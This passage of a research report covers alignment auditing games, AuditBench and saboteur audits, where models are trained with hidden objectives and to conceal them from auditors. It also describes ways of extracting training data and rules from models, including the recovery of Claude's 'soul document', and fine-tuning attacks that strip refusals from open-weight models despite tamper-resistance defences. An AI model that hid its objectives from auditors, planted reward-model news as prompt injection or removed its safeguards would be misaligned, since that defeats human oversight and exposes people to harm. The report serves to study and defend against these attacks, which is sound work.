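| 4 | Queries only | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

The hours for the successful teams cover the time until they discovered that the model knew about the supposed errors. Getting the full list was then easy, because they could search the data or ask the model what it knew about the study.

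Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. The researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active, one of which responded most strongly to the fictional documents. This method required the model's weights, and it also required the training data because researchers interpret a feature by looking at the training texts that activate it most.

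Team 3 had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and in practice never used the weights. Its members wrote the beginning of the model's reply, as if the model had started to list things it shouldn't mention, and let it continue. Across hundreds of samples, they noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They were about to search the data for those terms when another search, for a name from a reinforcement-learning example, found one of the fictional documents. The name appeared in both because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Marks and colleagues consider this a quirk of their set-up, but think the planned search would have found the documents immediately.

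Team 4 identified less than 15% of the model's odd behaviours and never found the cause. It came close at times, such as when the model rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 out of 10. But Team 4 had too many possible explanations, and couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each habit separately. The other teams could see that the training conversations looked fairly normal and didn't demonstrate all the habits. They could learn from what was missing, as an attacker who looks for gaps in safety data hopes to do.

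The most useful comparison here is between Teams 3 and 4, since both worked by querying the model. In the earlier notation, Team 3 had most of D and an outline of R, while Team 4 had neither. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the paper, states that access to the training data "proved crucial".

### How far to trust four teams

The same summary rightly advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic, so it differed from the others in its members as well as its access. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to data, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data access.

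Team 1's time is also a poor guide to how fast such an audit usually goes, because Team 1 was formed only after its researcher had succeeded. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. One member, working from New York, found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the team in California was awake. The organisers then made that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution Team 1, and the rest continued as Team 2.

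The game also made the data unusually helpful. The fictional documents explicitly explained the model's behaviour, which the training data of a real model may never do. They were also next to each other in the sample, so finding one meant finding several. In a separate test that didn't use the audited model, Marks and colleagues searched the data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence about concerning behaviours. One of the fictional documents was the 20th result. Someone picking documents at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one.

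That search worked because the researchers knew roughly what to look for. When they searched with examples of the odd behaviour itself, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, they mostly found similar text. With sparse autoencoders, they could still connect such examples to the fictional documents. So when nobody can describe the problem yet, having the weights as well as the data may help a lot.

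The game is somewhat relevant to the advice to keep safety data private. Marks and colleagues modelled Team 4's access on that of auditors outside the company, who would often be in the same position if all training data stayed secret. A developer could avoid this by showing the data to selected auditors in confidence. Independent researchers without that access would still have to work from queries alone, or from the weights if these are public.

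### Replays, a replication and AuditBench

AI agents can play the same game many times, which removes the differences between human teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic project from 2025, gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, searching its training data and inspecting its internal activity. The agent won 13% of the time, rising to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings. The researchers report that data search and interpretability tools were both key to winning, which agrees with the human teams' results. However, they developed the agents on this game, so the results may not carry over to other games.

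*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave the same objective to Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data. It didn't repeat the game with human teams, but it repeated two ways of querying the model that had worked on the original. One has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the other has it continue a text about the assistant. With Claude, the first had revealed information about the supposed errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. With the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero once the researchers had trained it to keep the secret.

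Knowing the secret didn't help an automated questioner either. In one test, Sheshadri and colleagues told the questioner which errors the model had learned to exploit, and the model still almost never confessed. An auditor can learn the answer from knowing about the training without the model becoming more likely to admit it, but an auditor who already has the training data doesn't need the confession.

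*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models instead of one. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from sample conversations. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which was more effective than the other. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

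With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best set of tools, in which a second model wrote varied openings for the investigated model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did less well, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent often made poor use of tools that had turned up relevant evidence, so a skilled person might get more from them. Still, the result makes it less likely that Team 4 failed mainly because it lacked the weights, which Team 3 never used.

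The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had been trained. Averaged over the sets of tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The model in the original game had learned about the errors from documents, so it may have been one of the easier kinds to investigate.

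None of the tools described in *AuditBench* gives the agent the training data, so the benchmark compares other kinds of access but doesn't measure how much the data would help. Someone could now measure this, because Sheshadri and colleagues released the data along with the models. The models trained on conversations would be an especially good test. Half of their 6,000 training conversations demonstrate the hidden behaviour, so an auditor would soon find examples, but might not recognise a subtle preference for one country as a pattern.

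In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report on another auditing game, in which a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, which made them easier to catch than the model in the original game.

### What an attacker could do with an auditor's findings

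An auditor's explanation of a model's behaviour can also help an attacker control it. For example, in one test, Marks and colleagues gave their model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered error in reward models, such as favouring blocks of code even where these serve no purpose. When asked about a different article, the model sometimes added a pointless block of code to its answer. It acted on the reported preferences more often when they were attributed to reward models than when they were attributed to other groups, such as mathematicians.

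An attacker who found the fictional documents in the training data could work out the hidden objective and plant false news about reward models in material the model will read. This prompt injection would contain no explicit instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions might miss it. Marks and colleagues meant the test only as evidence of what the model had learned, and the behaviour they induced was harmless. They didn't test whether the same method could make the model do something it would otherwise refuse.

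## How private training data and rules become known

A threat model in which the attacker has never seen the written rules or the safety data may only be accurate for a while. The developer might publish them later, or an outsider might get the model to reproduce them, infer facts about them from its behaviour, or find a leaked copy. What outsiders know about any one model's rules and data only grows, since nobody can take back a downloaded file. Whether a secret should count as protection therefore depends partly on how long it lasts. The rules for two of the best-known closed models are already public, and outsiders can partly reconstruct the training data of some open-weight models. None of the work described below recovered the safety examples of a closed model.

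### Published rules

By early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed specifications of how their models should behave, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine large developers. Meta had promised to publish one. The index lists none for Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Some of these companies may have unpublished specifications. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to include a specification in a report on each model, with a list of topics on which the model should refuse. Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. The measure doesn't itself require publication, but a company that follows it will have a written list of intended refusals that could leak.

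OpenAI's Model Spec is about 28,000 words long. It combines hard rules that users can't override with defaults that they can, and illustrates them with short examples, often of difficult prompts near a decision boundary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a public document helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug and gives them something specific to criticise. It adds that the Spec omits details such as the exact training recipe because these can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. In the earlier notation, a reader gets S but little of R.

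Even S is approximate. OpenAI tries to write the Spec for behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may not yet have learned the latest rules. The Spec also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update on 18 August that clarified how models should handle false premises and removed outdated guidance. An attacker therefore has to work out which version applies to which model. OpenAI has also released test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, and an outsider could run these to see which rules a model follows least reliably.

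Anthropic's constitution for Claude reveals a little more about training. Anthropic writes it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to generate training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, suitable responses, and rankings of possible responses. An outsider could have another model generate similar material from the same public text to get D̂, an approximation of the safety data. But the outsider wouldn't know how Anthropic prompted Claude or which results it kept.

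The constitution also allows for more specific guidelines on subjects such as cybersecurity requests and jailbreaking strategies. These guidelines would probably help an attacker more than the general principles do. Anthropic says it publishes the constitution so that people can tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour, which is much the same reason OpenAI gives.

### Published post-training data

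A company that publishes its rules may still keep its training data private. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that most companies were still opaque about their training data. Among the six companies it scored every year from 2023 to 2025, Anthropic rose from fifth to second, while OpenAI fell from second to sixth.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the main exception among the developers discussed so far. Ettinger and colleagues argue that a release should include every stage of a model's development, so that others can change any stage and trace the model's reasoning back to its training data. They name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open models. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), researchers downloaded successive versions of Ai2's OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and earlier Tülu 3 models in September and October 2026 without having to request permission.

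Ai2 also points to outside research that its openness made possible. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Olmo's training pipeline to develop a way to predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress. An attacker with the same data could presumably make similar predictions.

Data published for one model can reveal a lot about another. For Olmo 3's "Think" models, Ettinger and colleagues reused the safety prompts from Tülu 3 and had DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, write new responses. Someone who had studied Tülu 3's data therefore knew many of these prompts before Olmo 3 existed. In the preference stage, a large Qwen 3 model wrote the chosen replies and a very small one wrote the rejected replies. Both are open-weight, so an outsider with the prompts and the recipe could have produced similar pairs even if Ai2 had kept the originals private.

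Companies with private training data may draw on the same public collections. If a company does, an outsider who downloads those collections has some of its safety data, but doesn't know which examples those are.

### Recovering training data from a model

An attacker who has a model's weights may be able to extract some of its training data. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, extracted data used for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They define "alignment data" broadly, as any data that developers select to steer a model or improve particular skills. This includes data for mathematics, reasoning and reading long documents, so their results cover far more than safety data.

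Barbero and colleagues used the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, which models usually see only after pretraining. They gave a model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and let the model continue. The model made up a user's message and often an answer, and these tended to resemble its training examples.

To check the resemblance, they needed a model with public training data, so they chose OLMo 2, whose supervised fine-tuning set has about 939,000 examples. They searched that set for the closest match to each text the 13-billion-parameter version produced.

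The result depended heavily on what counts as a match. One conventional measure of similarity between two strings is

1 − d / L,

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and L is the length of the longer text. By the usual standard, a score above 0.9 counts as approximate memorisation. Among 100,000 generated texts, almost none qualified.

Barbero and colleagues then compared the texts by meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. After looking at examples, the researchers set the threshold for a match at 0.95.

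In one case, OLMo 2 produced a question about a loan at 12% simple interest that matched a training question almost word for word. The training example also had five answer options and some working, which the generated text lacked. The pair scored 0.43 on the string measure and 0.97 on the embedding measure. String matching would count the question as new, although a person would recognise it immediately.

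With a million generated texts, the embedding measure found far more matches than string matching did. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten. In a smaller test with 1,000 texts per method, the average similarity score of the closest match was 0.892 when the model started from the user marker and 0.857 when it started from only the marker that begins any text. Both averages are below the 0.95 threshold for recovery, so a typical generated text would not count as recovered.

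The factor of ten also depends on two thresholds that people chose by judgement. A score of 0.95 allows different numbers or answer options. This hardly matters to someone who wants useful training examples, but it would matter to someone who needs the exact record.

They also measured coverage, which shows how well the generated texts represent each training example. For a training example t, it is

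c(t) = max over g of e(t) · e(g),

where g ranges over the generated texts and e is the embedding. Coverage was very uneven. The model was more likely to reproduce examples that resembled text from earlier in its training, or that appeared in several versions. Generating more text can only raise coverage, but a rare example might take a very large number of attempts.

Huang and colleagues point out that extracted samples are usually biased, so they often give a poor picture of the dataset as a whole. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to find gaps in the safety data, because the training set may have contained requests in some language even if the recovered texts contain none. The attacker also can't compare the recovered texts with the real training set, so there is no direct way to tell which of the many plausible examples are close to real data.

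### Training a model on recovered data

Barbero and colleagues also tested whether the recovered data was good enough to train on. They filtered it with Gemini 2.5 and used about 930,000 examples to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same base model on the original dataset. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Original data | Recovered data |
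|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 25.3 | 24.9 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| DROP | Reading and calculation | 59.5 | 59.2 |

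The two models have similar averages, 50.9% and 49.7%. They differ most in following precise instructions, probably because the recovered data had too few examples of this. The recovered set was also smaller, with about 850 million tokens compared with 1.3 billion.

The comparison doesn't include the base model without fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of this performance came from the recovered data. Much of the model's knowledge and mathematical skill would have come from pretraining. None of the eight benchmarks measures refusals, so an attacker who built a surrogate this way might get a capable assistant that refuses quite different requests from the original.

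Barbero and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen 2.5 base model on 57,000 public problems, generated 100,000 texts from the trained model, and kept 57,000 of these after filtering. They then trained a second copy of the base model on the recovered problems, and it did about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

They found this surprising because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the questions. But in Open-Reasoner-Zero, another model trained from Qwen 2.5, training raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the model could reproduce some questions exactly.

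Supervised fine-tuning raises a similar puzzle, since developers usually train only on the answers. Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose that training on a question Q and its answer A changes the weights from θ to

θ′ = θ + η ∇log P(A | Q; θ),

where η is a small positive step size. The probability of the question then changes approximately as

log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η ∇log P(A | Q; θ) · ∇log P(Q; θ).

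If the dot product is positive, the change that makes the answer more probable also makes the question more probable. A developer who trains only on refusals could therefore still leave traces of the harmful requests in the model. The derivation shows when this would happen, but not how often.

The method requires control over the exact format of the model's input, including the turn markers. People who run an open-weight model have that control, but a closed service normally adds the markers itself. An attacker there would have to make ordinary text work like a marker. Barbero and colleagues, who tested only open models, consider this harder but not necessarily impossible.

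The attackers most likely to benefit are therefore those who have downloaded the weights of a model whose training data is undisclosed. Krauß and colleagues, and Zhang and Sun, assumed such an attacker and built their attacks from public or self-made prompts. That attacker could now also use prompts recovered from the model, although no experiment here tests whether these would work better.

### Inferring what was in the data

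An attacker can learn facts about a dataset without recovering it. In membership inference, the attacker already has an example and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it. This could help someone who has downloaded several publicly available safety datasets and wants to know which ones a particular company used.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) developed a membership inference attack for preference data, which compares the model with a reference model. A simple version of the idea would give a reply y to a prompt x the score

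s(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

where π is the probability under the target model and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. A high score means that the target finds the reply unusually probable, perhaps because it saw that reply in training. Preference training with DPO leaves a particularly direct trace of this kind. If the reference is the model from just before that stage, DPO's training objective raises β(s(y_c) − s(y_r)) for each record, where y_c is the chosen reply and y_r the rejected one. An unusually large difference is then evidence that the record was in the training data.

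The paper found that models trained with DPO are more exposed to membership inference than models trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method often used for RLHF. In theory, the two methods have equivalent objectives given enough data, but DPO tends to overfit to the preference records. An attacker who knows which method was used can therefore better judge how well membership inference is likely to work.

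An attacker who uses the simple score above needs the candidate example, the target model's token probabilities and a suitable reference model. A chat service that returns only text doesn't provide the probabilities. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* describes its framework as optimistic, meaning that it aims for a practical upper limit on the attack's success, so its results don't show what an ordinary user could achieve.

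In property inference, an attacker tries to learn about the dataset as a whole, such as what share of the examples has some characteristic. In the medical experiment by Huang and colleagues described earlier, attackers estimated the share of female patients. Black-box attackers could only query the model, while grey-box attackers also had knowledge of the fine-tuning and similar conversations on which to train surrogate models.

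For models built on the original Llama and trained only to produce the doctors' answers, the grey-box attacker's estimates were off by about 9 percentage points on average, and the black-box attacker's by about 18. When the models were trained on whole conversations, both attackers' errors were about 3 points, with the black-box attacker's slightly lower. In a similar test with Llama 3, the black-box attacker's error fell below 2 points with 500 generated texts.

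Huang and colleagues also tested how much the grey-box attacker depends on knowing the target's base model. They had it train surrogates from Llama 3 when the target came from the original Llama. For models trained only on the doctors' answers, this mismatch raised the error from about 7 points to about 20 when the true share of women was 30% or 70%. It made little difference for models trained on whole conversations.

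The equivalent attack on safety data might estimate how many examples concern cyberattacks or are in a particular language. A grey-box attacker could train the surrogates on public safety datasets. The medical results show that this kind of inference is possible, but safety examples are usually a small part of the training mixture, which could make their properties harder to detect.

Huang and colleagues tried to hide the true share by changing how the model samples its output. This defence depends on secrecy, and they acknowledge that it may fail if an attacker learns the default settings or has the weights.

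### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

A case from late 2025 shows that outsiders can recover training material from a closed model too. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Richard Weiss was trying to extract the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release. The model's output sometimes included a section called "soul overview", which seemed too specific for the model to have made up. Weiss regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical. He eventually recovered about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

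The text was not in the system prompt, so the model must have produced it from what it learned in training. Amanda Askell, who worked on the document at Anthropic, confirmed this publicly. In the statement Willison quotes, she said the text was "based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including with supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful", and that Anthropic already intended to release the full document.

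Anthropic published the new constitution on 21 January 2026, about seven weeks after the confirmation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the official release of the document that Weiss had found. But the published text has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the recovered one. The recovered text may be closer to what Opus 4.5 learned, even though the published text is authoritative. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the extraction.

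Weiss recovered the text without having the weights, so closed access evidently doesn't prevent every kind of recovery. A document that a developer uses repeatedly in training may be much easier to recover than a single safety example, just as OLMo 2 more readily reproduced examples that appeared in several versions. The recovered text contained the rules, and Askell's confirmation revealed a small part of the training recipe, but neither revealed the prompts and responses used to teach Claude to refuse.

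Weiss also had no original to compare the text with. Getting the same text repeatedly was good evidence that the model had memorised something, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Outsiders could not be sure the document was real before Askell's statement. An attacker who recovers secret rules cannot normally expect the developer to confirm them.

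## Attackers who hold the released weights

Someone who has downloaded a model may not need its rules or safety data. This attacker has the final weights, θ in the notation above, and can calculate how changing the prompt or the weights would alter the output. Krauß and colleagues, like Zhang and Sun, used such access to find and disable the parts of a model involved in refusing. An attacker can also retrain the model, which doesn't require understanding how it works inside.

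The developer also loses most of its other defences. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and nobody can monitor what they do with it or recall the copies. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make that harder.

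### Undoing refusals with a few examples

A fine-tuning attack works like the supervised stage of safety training, except that the attacker pairs each harmful prompt h with an answer c that complies, and adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ ℓ(h, c),

where ℓ is again the negative log-likelihood. Many attackers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone, so it needs much less computing power.

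A few examples can be enough because the model already learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and safety training mostly affected whether it would use them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" to capabilities that remain underneath.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) is the best-known early demonstration. It showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, substantially undermined the model's safety training. The researchers didn't have the model's weights, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it. They took the examples from a dataset published by Anthropic, so they needed none of OpenAI's safety data. They tested the model on different requests and found that the damage went well beyond the ten in the examples.

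Other experiments are less clear on this point because the attacker and the developer take their data from the same source. In a test in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), the data that taught a version of Llama 2 to refuse and the attacker's harmful examples both came from BeaverTails, the public collection that Hsiung and colleagues also used. A larger share of harmful examples did more damage. Because this attacker had something close to D, the safety data, the test can't show whether unrelated examples would have worked as well.

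### Two claims of durability

By 2024, researchers had begun to publish defences meant to survive retraining. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) first does something similar and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, presents it as the first method to withstand the paper's red-teaming.

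In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested both defences, mostly under the original conditions. The models are now old, but the study still illustrates how fragile claims of durability can be. TAR's test measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, where guessing gives about 25%.

| Defence | Original result | What Qi and colleagues changed | New result |
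|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 examples | Shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times | In two of three settings, the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model |
| RepNoise | As above | Retrained on 100 harmless examples | Harmful answers largely returned |
| TAR | Two attacks failed completely and a third reached about 45% accuracy | Ran each attack five times | The best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model |
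| TAR, first version | About 25% accuracy before any retraining | Used the model's normal chat format and read its full answers | Above 45%, still without retraining |

The original RepNoise test always presented the examples in the same order, so repeating it would have given the same result. A real attacker can rerun the attack and keep the most successful version.

The TAR paper reported tests against 28 "adversaries", but 20 of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Its main table gave the average result, but an attacker needs only one success. The paper itself also reported a LoRA attack that largely broke the defence. Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the rating on some safes, which certifies that an expert with common burglary tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in.

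### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. These included base models, ordinary chat models, and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might. Six used harmful examples, some of them in other languages or combined with jailbreak techniques. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while the model was running, without changing its weights.

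The benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.85 is therefore not an attack success rate of 85%. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of training settings and selected the one that would

maximise H(θ′) subject to U(θ′) ≥ 0.9 U(θ),

where θ′ stands for the weights after the attack, H is the average harmfulness score, and U is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test mentioned earlier. The condition matters because an attack can wreck the model. Without it, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and probably wouldn't have been much help to anyone.

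Even with this condition, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller test on larger models, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

The makers of the Qwen and Mistral models in this test had not disclosed their alignment training methods, and keeping them secret evidently did not protect the models. Mistral is weak evidence, since its chat model already scored 0.64 before any attack and had little safety training to lose. The Qwen results are more informative. Qwen3's post-trained versions resisted slightly better than its base models, whereas Llama 3's post-trained versions ended up slightly more harmful than its base models, apparently because they wrote better answers.

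The added defences helped little. The worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.88 without a defence and 0.87 with the CRL defence. Another defence, TAR, lowered it to about 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but the TAR model also got more questions wrong.

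Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. They then tuned two of the defences against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength LoRA attack, the score with the same defence was still 0.82 or higher. A developer who reported only the result for the weaker attack would give a very misleading picture of the model.

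*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources than retraining. It treats resistance to fine-tuning alone as an incomplete standard.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the model

If safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, a developer can instead try to keep the model from acquiring it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the pretraining data. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology, and found no loss of unrelated abilities.

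O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific documents. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. The researchers had also used these documents to generate the filter's list of terms, so the attacker had unusually suitable training data.

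This protection doesn't depend on keeping the training method secret. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, though they withheld the removed documents as a precaution. An attacker who knows exactly how the filter works still has to supply the missing subject knowledge.

Getting suitable data could be the expensive part of an attack. The documents came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that good material for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of computing at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. In its experiments on models of protein sequences, retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance for at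 most about $80.

An attacker who has the facts may not need to retrain the model. The filtered models did well on questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking, the defence that Nasr and colleagues later attacked, made supplying passages less effective, but no model withstood this combined with fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that relies on a supplied passage offers limited help if the attacker could have found and read the passage without it.

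Filtering is also better at removing knowledge than at shaping behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filtering out a whole scientific field can give lasting protection, but that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text doesn't reliably make a model keep refusing harmful requests. Filtering out harmful text therefore can't replace safety training.

### How durable is filtering?

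Later results vary widely. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 0.10 million tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. When they also trained the model during pretraining to predict medical text badly, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many.

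These numbers are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style, which a model can pick up quickly without learning much medicine. A token count therefore means little unless readers also know what the attacker had to achieve with those tokens.

Filtering's advantage over other defences also varies with what the filter removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), attackers needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to undo document filtering as to undo an unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. They needed 13 times as many when the filter removed individual tokens.

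Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the missing information explains the resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output but respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the original models' weights without changing their output, then gave each model the same short retraining on biology questions. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three runs.

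| Model | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten weights | 61.5 | 42.7 |

With its original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the gap on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it look about as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own. That seems too strong, since the rewritten filtered model still did 6 points worse than the original unfiltered model on new questions, although results varied by several points between runs. The retraining was also much shorter than in *Deep Ignorance*. But the experiment shows that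 attacking only the original weights can overstate how well filtering protects a model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

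They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking competitions.

In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with browsing. Training the model on hacking made little difference, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it had hints.

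OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either area. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them much. They had not retrained the competing models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller.

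The model's refusals had not survived, so the case for release rested on what it couldn't do. That case compared the model with others available in mid-2025, and doesn't apply to the more capable open models released since. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that other leading developers of open-weight models tested them thoroughly with the safeguards removed.

### What the recipe or the data adds

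The clearest evidence that knowing a defence helps someone who already has the weights comes from experiments on TAR. Qi and colleagues noticed that TAR made the first steps of retraining unstable, which could ruin the model before it relearned anything. Their attack avoided this instability and succeeded consistently, where earlier attacks had succeeded only sometimes. The gain was mainly in reliability, because repeating the earlier attacks could already recover most of the lost accuracy. The new attack also didn't require secret details of the defence, since anyone who retrains the model can see the instability.

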